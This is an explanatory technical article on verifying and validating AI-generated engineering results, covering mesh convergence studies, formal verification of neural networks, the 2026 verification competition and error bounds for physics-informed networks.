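# Verification and Validation of AI-Generated Engineering Results

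## What do verification and validation mean for an AI-generated result?

In computational engineering, engineers use verification and validation to decide whether a computed result is good enough to act on. Verification shows that a computer solved a model's equations correctly and accurately enough. Validation compares the model with measurements to judge whether it represents the real system well enough for a stated use. Engineers developed both for simulation programs that people wrote from known physical equations, but AI systems now supply many of the same results. In *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) describe fast approximations of computationally intensive simulations, generated technical content, and software agents that coordinate whole series of simulations. They consider good predictive performance alone insufficient for engineering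 use.

In a hypothetical case, a neural network predicts that the peak stress (internal force per unit of area) in a metal bracket will be 180 megapascals (MPa). The allowable stress, the most that the design rules permit for this material, is 250 MPa, so the engineer concludes that the bracket is safe. The margin looks comfortable because the true stress would have to exceed the prediction by 39% to reach the limit. *DeepJEB* (2024) describes a real network of this kind, which predicts structural performance from shape, and a dataset of synthetic jet-engine brackets that includes maximum stress among the recorded properties.

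"The bracket is safe" bundles together five claims, and any one of them can fail while the other four hold:

1. The specification captures the requirement. The requirement, in ordinary language, is that the bracket must not break in service. The specification, a statement precise enough to check, is that the peak stress under a stated load stays below 250 MPa. A bracket can meet that specification and still crack after a million load cycles.
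2. The equations describe the bracket. An analyst might treat the metal as flawless and the bolted end as perfectly rigid.
3. The computer solved the equations accurately.
4. The program that ran is the program that somebody checked.
5. The conditions in service are the ones that the analyst assumed, such as the size and direction of the load.

Computer arithmetic alone can make a program violate a property that has been correctly proved for the exact function it implements. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function used inside neural networks that divides x by 1 + |x|. In exact arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output. In the 32-bit arithmetic that machine-learning software typically uses, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994.

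### Numerical verification and validation

Engineers have well-established procedures for the claim about accuracy. The laws of elasticity and fluid flow are partial differential equations, which relate the rates at which quantities change from point to point. Nobody can solve them with a formula for a shape like a bracket, so a finite-element program divides the bracket into a mesh of many small elements and computes an approximate solution. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), separates two checks on such a program. Code verification determines whether the code implements the mathematical model correctly. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in the quantity of interest for a particular application, which is the output the decision depends on. For the bracket, this is the peak stress.

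Code verification needs a problem with a known answer. Equations complicated enough to be useful rarely have one, so engineers make one up, using the method of manufactured solutions that Roy describes in the encyclopedia entry *Verification*. They write the equation as L(u) = 0, where u is the unknown field, such as temperature, and L stands for the operations the equation applies to u. They then choose a smooth function û. It almost certainly doesn't satisfy the equation, so substituting it leaves a remainder, s = L(û). This makes û an exact solution of the altered equation L(u) = s. The engineers run the program on the altered equation with finer and finer meshes and compare each output with û.

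The test depends on how fast the error shrinks as the mesh is refined, because a coding mistake can spoil this rate even when the error looks small. Roy tests a steady heat conduction code using a made-up temperature field of sines and cosines around 400 kelvin, on five meshes from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. For the numerical scheme used, halving the mesh spacing should cut the error to a quarter. The observed rate approached this value as the meshes became finer. Roy counts the code as verified "for the options exercised", so any part of the program that the test did not run remains unchecked.

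For the real bracket there is no exact answer to compare with, and solution verification has to work from the pattern of the approximate ones. Suppose a finite-element program gives peak stresses of 164, 176 and 179 MPa on meshes with elements of 4, 2 and 1 mm. Call these f₃, f₂ and f₁, and let r = 2 be the refinement factor. The observed order of accuracy is

p = ln[(f₂ − f₃)/(f₁ − f₂)] / ln r = ln(12/3) / ln 2 = 2,

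so the error is falling with the square of the element size. If that pattern continues, the remaining error on the finest mesh is (f₁ − f₂)/(rᵖ − 1) = 3/3 = 1 MPa, and the exact solution of the equations lies near 180 MPa. This step is Richardson extrapolation. Engineers usually multiply the error estimate by a safety factor, such as 1.25 or a more cautious 3, and quote the product as the numerical uncertainty.

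The estimate holds only if the meshes are already fine enough for the pattern to have set in, which Roy calls extremely difficult to achieve in complex applications. A mesh study also can't reveal that a program is solving the wrong equations, because its answers settle down just as well. In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos (2026) planted five one-line mistakes in a correct program that computes the electrical impedance between an electrode and heart tissue. All five faulty versions passed a mesh study. One treated a grounded boundary as insulated and gave 94.16 ohms, against a true value of 93.95. Another swapped the conductivities of blood and tissue and gave 136.7 ohms. Dovelos adds that manufactured solutions provide evidence about a code's performance on test problems, but not about the accuracy of a particular output.

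*What is Verification and Validation?*, a leaflet by ASME and NAFEMS (an international association for engineering simulation), treats verification as a matter of mathematics and validation as a matter of physics. To validate the bracket model, engineers would bolt a real bracket to a test rig, load it, measure the strains and compare them with the model's predictions. The leaflet recommends that the experimenters withhold their results until the modellers have finished, because people who know the answer tend to tune the model towards it. It also illustrates how equations can differ from the real object with the example of a perfectly "clamped" end, which is easy to specify mathematically but has never been achieved in a laboratory.

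Agreement with test data validates a model for the conditions tested. ASME calls these conditions the validation domain and distinguishes them from the domain of intended use, which may extend well beyond them. Tests with a steady load at room temperature give little support to predictions for a vibrating bracket beside a hot engine. Even within the validation domain, the acceptable disagreement between model and measurement depends on the uncertainties in both.

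### The other meaning of verification

In formal methods, the mathematical analysis of programs and hardware designs, "verification" instead means proving that a system satisfies its specification. *Formal Methods in Industry* (2024), a survey, notes that such a proof is conclusive, unlike testing and inspection, but only for the system at the level of abstraction used to describe it. The proof cannot establish whether the specification expresses what the engineer wanted.

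For a neural network f, Manino and colleagues write the property to be proved as

x ∈ D_in ⇒ f(x) ∈ D_out,

which means that every input in one set gives an output in another. An engineer might prove that for every load up to 10 kilonewtons and every wall thickness from 4 to 6 mm, the bracket network predicts less than 250 MPa. That would be a theorem about the network's output and nothing more. It would also hold for a useless network that predicted 180 MPa for every bracket ever drawn.

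The two senses of verification therefore need separate names. Numerical verification shows that a model's equations were solved correctly and accurately enough. Formal verification proves that a program, network or design satisfies a precisely stated property. Systems engineers define verification and validation differently again, and ASME warns its students not to confuse those definitions with the ones used in simulation.

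### Four kinds of AI-generated result

The bracket network is a surrogate model, a fast approximation trained to imitate a slow simulation or an experiment. It contains no equations of elasticity. If the training data came from a finite-element program, the network can at best reproduce that program's answers, including its errors. *Ensure machine learning results are accurate*, a Sandia News article, explains that a learned model depends on data from the start, whereas a conventional model starts from physics and uses data for calibration and validation. The makers of a learned model therefore have to establish the credibility of the data before anything else.

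A neural network can also replace the finite-element program itself. In that case, its developers train it on the equation instead of on solved cases. They put the network's output into the equation, compute the residual (what is left over, as with the manufactured solution above), and adjust the network until the residual is small at many points. Engineers can later check the network's output against the same equation, although a small residual does not guarantee a small error in the stress.

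AI can also generate artefacts, such as the geometry of a bracket, a simulation code, or a script that sets up an analysis. Engineers can, and need to, read, run and test these like any other geometry or code. Dovelos had language models write three solvers for the electrode problem. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a correct one in 88 lines. Qwen 3.8, a smaller open model, wrote the other two. One crashed. The other ran to 814 lines, never solved the equation, and missed the true value by a factor of 1.5 million, yet its answers converged smoothly as the mesh became finer. Dovelos notes that testing it against a manufactured solution would have exposed the error. Three programs are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

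An AI system can also generate a proof, for instance that the software controlling a test rig never commands more than the rated load. If the proof is in a formal language, a small program can check each step, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. The engineer still has to read the statement it proves.

### Why the classical procedures do not carry over

Manufactured solutions and mesh studies apply to a solver written by a language model just as they do to one written by a person. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) explains why networks that predict stresses or solve equations are harder to verify. A mesh study works because engineers know from theory how fast the error should fall as the mesh is refined. Neural networks have no general convergence rate, so engineers have no expected rate to compare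 with the observed one. Networks also have no standard refinement procedure like reducing a mesh's element size, since their makers can add neurons, layers, training examples or training time.

Training makes matters worse because it adjusts the network's internal numbers step by step to reduce the error, and it can get stuck in a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves although much better settings exist. A larger network can then be less accurate than a smaller one, and an engineer who sees this cannot easily tell whether the cause is a coding mistake or an unlucky training run.

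In one of Dovelos's experiments, nobody could have known beforehand which of two changes to a Fourier neural operator, a type of network that predicts whole fields, would narrow its guaranteed error intervals. Increasing the training set from 64 to 256 simulations left the intervals almost unchanged, at roughly 0.9 to 1.3% of the impedance. Doubling the number of Fourier modes in each direction, which lets the network represent finer patterns, narrowed them to between 0.57 and 0.84%.

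Developers mostly report test error, the error on solved cases held out of training. Jakeman and colleagues consider this insufficient by itself, because a single figure for a single training set does not show how the error falls as the data grow. A benchmark of real bracket simulations has two further weaknesses. *Architecture-Aware Mixed Precision for Replica-Exchange Training of Geometry-Aware Neural Operators* (2026) uses 6,315 cases, covering 2,105 bracket shapes under three loads each, and holds out 1,263 cases for testing. It splits the data by case, not by shape, so 98.2% of the shapes in the test set also occur in training under another load. The paper acknowledges that the benchmark therefore does not measure performance on unseen shapes, which an engineer with a new bracket would want to know. The error measure also pools 3,000 sampled points per case. Peak stress occurs at one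 spot, often an inside corner, so a network can have a low pooled error and still miss the peak badly.

Jakeman and colleagues respond with 16 recommendations in four groups:

- Under problem definition, developers state the purpose of the model, its quantities of interest, and the domains in which they verified, calibrated and validated it and in which others will apply it.
- Under verification, they test the code on idealised problems and the accuracy of its solutions on realistic benchmarks.
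- Under validation, they compare the model with requirements specific to its purpose and quantify the uncertainty of its predictions.
- Under continuous credibility building, they document the data, the processing of the data, the model's sensitivities and the choice of training settings.

The verification items still separate code verification from solution verification, but they rely on benchmarks in place of convergence theorems, and benchmarks are weaker evidence. Some researchers have begun to use the list. *Enabling Real-Time Training of a Wildfire-to-Smoke Map with Multilinear Operators* (2026) includes it in an appendix, with a tick and a pointer to the evidence for nearly every item and "N/A" for calibration. The pointers help readers find the evidence quickly, but readers still have to judge its quality.

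### What a checker's verdict is worth

Some checks return a verdict instead of an estimate. A checker is sound if it never accepts something that violates the specification. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. Many fast checkers for neural networks are sound but incomplete. *FAME* (2026), a paper on formal explanations of network decisions, explains that they compute outer limits on what the network can output and, to be safe, make those limits too wide. Suppose the bracket network never predicts more than 205 MPa for the permitted loads, but the checker can establish only that the prediction stays below 262 MPa. The checker cannot confirm the true property "below 250 MPa", so it returns "don't know", which is not evidence that the network violates the property.

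For safety, soundness matters more, and a tool can be unsound even when the method it implements is sound. Manino and colleagues ran eight automated software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict for 11% of them and a wrong one for 3%.

Guarantees also differ in what they cover. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) distinguishes worst-case guarantees from probabilistic ones. A worst-case guarantee for the bracket network might be that for every shape and load in a stated range, the prediction is within 10 MPa of the finite-element result. This covers the engineer's bracket if it is in that range. A probabilistic guarantee might be that the prediction is that close for 95% of brackets from the population that supplied the test cases. About 50 out of 1,000 brackets would then have prediction errors above 10 MPa,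 and those could all be the ones with thin walls.

Dovelos makes the same distinction between average guarantees and bounds on individual outputs. Guarantees from test data hold on average over random draws, and they no longer apply under distribution shift, when the cases in use differ from the cases in the test. An error bound computed for one particular output holds for that output wherever its input lies, though it may be too wide to be useful. According to the workshop report, probabilistic guarantees remain attractive because they are more feasible for complex systems, but they are difficult to use in reasoning about larger systems, particularly where AI components and conventional software work together.

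## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

To give a worst-case guarantee about a neural network f, a verifier has to decide whether f(x) lies in a set Y of acceptable outputs for every input x in a set X, which is usually infinite. An example is the bracket property that predicted stress is below 250 MPa for every permitted load and wall thickness. Testing can disprove such a property by finding one bad input, but it can't prove the property, however many tests pass.

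Properties of a trained network can be proved because the network is an explicit formula, however long. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a function that multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies an activation function to the result. A network is a chain of layers. Most verification research concerns networks whose activation function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

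Bollig's lecture notes contain two tiny networks of the same structure. The first returns exactly the larger of two numbers. The second has untidier weights:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.07 + 0.24 ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84 ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97 ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

Bollig lists three of this network's outputs: 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). All three are within about 0.2 of the larger input. An engineer could not conclude from them that the output stays within 0.5 of the larger input whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 10, because at (10, 0) the output is 10.853. The second ReLU has a positive input at all three listed points, and the large errors occur where its input is negative.

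### Interval bounds, linear bounds and splitting

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. This is true because y is the absolute value of x and has a maximum of 1.

Interval propagation, the method that requires the least computation, carries a lower and an upper limit for every quantity through the network, one layer at a time. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative one. In the example, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1]. The verifier therefore calculates a range of [0, 2] for their sum, y, and cannot prove that y stays within the limit of 1.5. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact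 that both terms depend on the same x, and in a deep network the resulting overestimates accumulate from layer to layer.

Linear relaxation keeps the connection. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper lines are ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds them, x cancels and y ≤ 1 remains, which proves the property without any further work. In a network with many layers, the verifier substitutes such lines backwards from the output until it has trapped the output between two linear functions of the input. Finding the extremes of a linear function over a box is easy.

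The third technique, branch and bound, divides X into parts and bounds each part separately. If X is split at x = 0 in the example, even the interval method works. On [−1, 0] the first term is zero and the second lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. On [0, 1] the second term is zero and the first lies in [0, 1], so y again lies in [0, 1]. The two halves cover X, so y ≤ 1.5 holds throughout.

Linear bounds often need splitting too. The function g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5 on the same range, but the best lines prove only that g ≤ 0.75. After a split at zero, g is 0 on the left half. On the right half, ReLU(x) is exactly x, and the lower line with α = 1 gives g ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

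Modern verifiers combine these methods in a loop. They first search for a counterexample, typically by following the network's gradient towards a violation. If the search fails, they compute bounds. If the bounds are inconclusive, they split the input range, or split a single ReLU into the cases where its input is positive (on) and negative (off), and start again on each part. The loop ends when the verifier has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. The strongest current tool, α,β-CROWN, is named after two of its methods. α-CROWN tunes the free slopes to tighten the bounds, and β-CROWN includes the on/off conditions from earlier splits when computing them.

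### Why exact verification is hard

Fixing every ReLU as on or off turns the network into a linear function, and a linear program then finds the worst input quickly. Bollig's second network has three ReLUs, so it has at most eight on/off patterns, three of which matter for inputs between 0 and 10. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Exact solvers can use a mixed-integer program to choose the pattern. For each undecided ReLU, y = ReLU(z), they add a binary variable a and the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − l(1 − a). Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and a = 0 forces y = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the linear relaxation above, which is quick to solve but no longer exact.

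Complexity theory explains why nobody has found a method that is both exact and always fast. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the question is whether X contains an input whose output lies outside Y. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, use the on/off pattern as the certificate, since a linear program can check it. The problem is also NP-complete, which means that every other problem in NP can be translated into it.

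3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, can be translated into a question about a neural network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. In the network, an input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(r − p − q) then outputs 1 if the example clause fails and 0 if it holds. The expression ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) is zero when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be zero excludes the values in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some choice of inputs from 0 to 1 makes all these quantities zero. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such inputs exist could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

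Verification remains hard even for simpler architectures. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is coNP-hard even for two layers. The class is coNP because "the property holds for all inputs" is the opposite of "a counterexample exists", but an exact verifier has to settle both. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four neurons wide, if they can be deep.

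These theorems describe the worst case. Unless P = NP, every exact verifier needs more than polynomial time on some networks, but a given bracket network may not be one of them. A ReLU needs no splitting if its input stays positive, or stays negative, over all of X. The work depends on how many ReLUs remain undecided, which grows with the size of both X and the network. If there are few inputs, an engineer can also cut X into small boxes. Ten slices along each input make 100,000 boxes for five inputs, which is manageable, but 10³⁰ for 30 inputs.

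### ACAS Xu, then and now

For years the best-known test of these methods was a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and returns five scores, and the system issues the turn advisory with the lowest score. In 2017 Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks, together with a solver, Reluplex. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

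*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares current tools on the same 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Three tools solved all of them, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. α,β-CROWN completed many of the proofs in about two seconds each.

ACAS Xu therefore no longer separates the best tools, and researchers have started to adapt it. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites ACAS Xu and other old networks so that they compute the same function with more undecided ReLUs. Two tools solved all 120 of its instances as well.

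### What the 2026 competition found

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. In 2026 they ran 13 tools on 24 benchmarks in the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 main-track benchmarks the year before. The 2026 benchmarks contain 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

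A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150 points, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. The penalty is large enough to change the ranking. On one benchmark, SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and one wrong one and finished with 440 points, behind the tool Vibecheck, which gave 53 correct answers and no wrong ones and finished with 530.

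| Tool | Solved (of 3,373) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the instances. These include all 1,080 instances in one benchmark on very small text classifiers, with about 4,000 parameters each. Without that benchmark, the share is 91%.

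SuperSimple, in the last row, is a deliberately plain baseline that searches for counterexamples, computes linear bounds and stops if they don't suffice. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so the comparison isn't on equal terms, but the results match the worked examples above, in that a simple search finds most violations while proofs usually need splitting. Its author offers the tool as a guide to what non-experts can expect. For an engineering office, 46% may be more realistic than 94%, since the competing teams choose their own tools' settings and most of the benchmarks are familiar from earlier years.

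Vibecheck came second in the competition although AI wrote its code. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The result is good evidence that AI can now write a competitive verifier, but weaker evidence that the verifier is free of errors, because of how the competition detects errors.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an answer that the property holds comes with nothing to check. For most instances the organisers do not know the correct answer, so they learn that a "holds" answer is wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The errors recorded for α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple, and the single error recorded for a tool named CORA, were all found on two synthetic benchmarks whose makers had built in known answers or hidden counterexamples. A zero in the last column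 therefore means only that nobody exposed an error. The column also counts both false verdicts and violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample. One entrant, Agate, had 955 such entries, and its developer attributes its poor showing partly to a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. The organisers eventually want to require a checkable proof for every "holds" answer.

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which covered changes to anywhere from one to all 150,528 pixel values. Two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters were much harder to verify, and α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of their 200 instances. The benchmark's makers had removed the easy cases, which exaggerates the contrast, but size is still clearly a poor guide to difficulty. Another tool,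 ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. It may use a much better method, or it may be unsound on these networks. The benchmark can't show which, because its makers had also removed most instances with counterexamples. ACT did give ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere.

The sets X in these successful proofs are often tiny. The transformer properties allow each colour value to change by 1/255, one step on the usual scale. Another benchmark covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. For engineers, the number of inputs matters more than the number of network parameters. A surrogate model whose inputs are five design parameters resembles ACAS Xu, so a proof over its whole design range is realistic. A surrogate that takes thousands of mesh coordinates resembles an image classifier, so engineers can expect proofs only for shapes almost identical to a given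 one.

A benchmark from Collins Aerospace falls between these extremes. Its networks predict the remaining life of aircraft components from 400 to 800 sensor readings. The properties to be verified include robustness to sensor error, monotonicity (the prediction moves in the expected direction as a reading changes) and limits on the predicted life for given ranges of readings. Seven tools solved all 62 instances.

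### Does the proof hold for the program that runs?

Most of these proofs concern a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, no number lies between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so computing 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order, and therefore the result, can differ between machines or runs. *TAO* (2025) attributes the variation in deployed systems to the order of such sums, the merging of several operations into one, and scheduling.

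*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of soundness that earlier work had conflated. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the output of the ideal network, even though the verifier itself rounds. A practically sound verifier bounds every output the deployed program can produce. The paper proves that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. If the hardware may add numbers in any order, then for some inputs an interval calculation in one order misses a result that another order produces.

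They also built networks whose behavior depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one precision and 0.11% in the other. All ten verifier configurations tested failed on at least two of the four kinds of network. An attacker would have to build such networks deliberately, so the experiments give little evidence of how often rounding invalidates proofs about honestly trained networks. Szász and colleagues offer no practically sound verifier, but they point out that the problem shrinks if the deployment is deterministic, because a verifier that follows the same order, precision and rounding as the program gives valid bounds.

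The competition organisers had the same problem when judging counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted an input that violated the property to within a small tolerance. That enlarged the set of permitted inputs, so the rules could count both tools as correct when one proved a property and another refuted it. In 2026 the input must lie exactly in X, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of one program. If that output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the organisers do not use the result as evidence against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so the verdict in the closest cases depends on that program.

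One way to account for rounding is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues apply software verifiers to the network's actual code, including its rounding, but the tools settled few of those cases correctly. Another way is to analyze the network as exact mathematics and add a proven allowance for rounding, as Murray (2026) does in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

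Murray starts from a quick check for classifiers. Let m be the margin by which the winning class beats a rival at input x, and let L be a constant such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most Ld. If m is greater than Lε for every rival, every input within distance ε of x gets the same class. Tobler and colleagues had already built and formally verified a certifier of this kind that computes in exact fractions. Its guarantee still applies only to a network that computes without rounding.

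Murray found false certificates from this certifier. For normally trained image classifiers, they appeared only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. A search at the usual distances found none. Murray then altered the weights of a digit classifier so that large internal values cancelled. This lowered its accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the usual distance. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the running program classified differently.

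The remedy is to require a larger margin. Murray bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within distance ε, and the new certifier requires m to exceed Lε by at least that amount. On handwritten digits, this lowers the certified share of test images from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the share falls from 46.12% to 18.90%, or to 32.95% if the engineer first measures the rounding errors by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic. The larger margin does not reduce the certified share when the network itself runs in 64 bits, but the certifier approves no inputs for a network that runs in 16 bits.

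Murray wrote the theory with the help of generative AI and checked it in Rocq, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The certifier is a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified. The theory also assumes standard rounding, so the guarantee does not cover a runtime that rounds differently.

According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA all assume real arithmetic, both for the network and for their own calculations. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, but only on an ordinary processor. How much this matters depends on where the network came from. If a verifier bounds the predicted stress at 240 MPa against a limit of 250 MPa, and the engineer's own team trained the network, ordinary 32-bit rounding error will almost never exceed the 10 MPa margin. If the weights were downloaded from a stranger, the engineer can't rely on this and needs either a bound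 on the rounding error or a verifier matched to the deployed program.

### What such a proof leaves out

Many of the properties in these benchmarks concern robustness, which means that the output should not change much, or the chosen class should not change at all, when the input changes slightly. Robustness around a point does not show that the value at that point is right. The useless network that predicts 180 MPa for every bracket would be perfectly robust. In Murray's results on HIGGS, a benchmark from particle physics, 82.88% of the 500,000 test cases receive a robustness certificate in real arithmetic, but only 62.69% are both certified and correctly classified. Roughly one certified case in four is therefore misclassified.

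Researchers prove robustness because they can state it mathematically. Bollig observes that nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Engineering surrogates are easier to specify because the quantities they should reproduce usually obey known equations. For example, one VNN-COMP benchmark contains networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. It attaches the equations for power balance and line limits to each network's output, so that a verifier can bound the worst violation over a range of demands. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 instances, proving 62 and refuting six.

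Such a proof covers a single evaluation of the network, so a controller whose outputs affect its next inputs needs a further argument. The proof also limits how much the prediction can violate the equations, but does not bound the prediction's error.

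## Can the error of a neural network's solution to an equation be bounded?

For many equations, an engineer can bound the error of the network's solution by combining a limit on how far the solution violates the equation with a limit on how much error a violation of that size can cause. The result is an a posteriori error bound, which is computed from the network's solution without knowing the true one. Mathematicians developed such bounds for finite-element programs, and several groups have adapted them to neural networks.

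### How a network solves an equation

Researchers call a network trained on the equation itself, instead of on solved cases, a physics-informed neural network (PINN). It takes a position and a time and returns, say, the temperature there, and software can differentiate it. For an equation u′ = f(t, u) with starting value a, a network v has the residual

R(t) = v′(t) − f(t, v(t)).

Training reduces the sum of the average of R² over a random sample of times and the squared starting error (v(0) − a)². Developers can also build in the starting value, for example by setting v(t) = a + t·h(t), where h is the network.

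A small training loss does not guarantee an accurate solution, partly because the residual can be large between the sampled times. The average residual can also be small when the network has learned the wrong kind of solution. In *Learn and Verify*, Tanaka and Yatabe (2026) trained networks on the logistic equation u′ = u(1 − u/2) with u(0) = 0.5, whose solution rises towards 2. Training often failed, probably in part because the constant zero also satisfies the equation. A curve that starts at 0.5, sinks to zero and stays there therefore has a residual only while it sinks. Tanaka and Yatabe added a penalty for solutions near which small disturbances grow, and with a strong enough penalty, almost all of 100 training runs came within 10% of the true solution. They could count the failures because this equation has a known solution, but the equations engineers need to solve usually don't.

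### The residual principle

Take the equation u′ = au, and let e = u − v be the error. The true solution satisfies u′ = au and the network satisfies v′ = av + R. Subtracting gives

e′ = ae − R.

The residual feeds the error, while the equation makes the existing error grow or shrink. The solution is

e(t) = e^{at} e(0) − ∫₀ᵗ e^{a(t−s)} R(s) ds.

If the network starts at exactly the right value and its residual never exceeds δ in size, then

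|e(t)| ≤ δ(e^{at} − 1)/a.

Suppose δ = 0.001. For u′ = −2u, the bound is 0.001 × (1 − e^{−2t})/2, so the error never exceeds 0.0005. For u′ = +2u, the bound at t = 5 is 0.001 × (e¹⁰ − 1)/2, or about 11. A constant residual of 0.001 does produce an error that large, so the bound is not overly cautious. For an engineer who needs u to within 0.01, the same residual therefore guarantees enough accuracy in the first equation but not in the second. Whether an error of 11 is acceptable also depends on the size of the solution. If the growing solution starts at 1, it reaches about 22,000 by t = 5, and an error of 11 is only 0.05% of that. If it starts at 0.0001, it reaches 2.2, and the bound is five times the solution.

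The same argument works for any linear equation Bu = f, where B stands for the operations that the equation applies to u. Up to its sign, the residual is f − Bv = B(u − v), so undoing B turns the residual into the error. Hence

error ≤ stability constant × size of the residual,

where the stability constant is the largest factor by which undoing B can magnify anything. Mathematicians can often derive this constant from the equation and the shape of the region, without knowing the solution.

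### Certified solutions of the heat and wave equations

Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, turn the residual principle into an algorithm for partial differential equations. Their examples are the heat equation, ∂u/∂t = κΔu, and the wave equation, ∂²u/∂t² = c²Δu, where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives in space. They solve both on a unit line, square or cube for one unit of time, with u = 0 on the boundary. Multiplying the network's output by a factor such as x(1 − x) makes the boundary values exactly right. The remaining causes of error are a mismatch with the starting temperature g and the residual R. For the heat equation, their estimate is

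E ≤ α‖g − v₀‖ + β‖R‖, with α = 1 + √κ + 1/√κ and β = (2 + 1/√κ + 1/κ)/√λ₁.

Here v₀ is the network's starting temperature, and λ₁ is dπ² for a unit box in d dimensions. The double bars denote the L² norm, the square root of the integral of the square, which on these domains is the root-mean-square value. E is the sum of the error's largest root-mean-square value at any moment, a measure of its gradient, and a measure of its rate of change. With κ = 0.1 and d = 1, α is about 4.5 and β is about 4.8.

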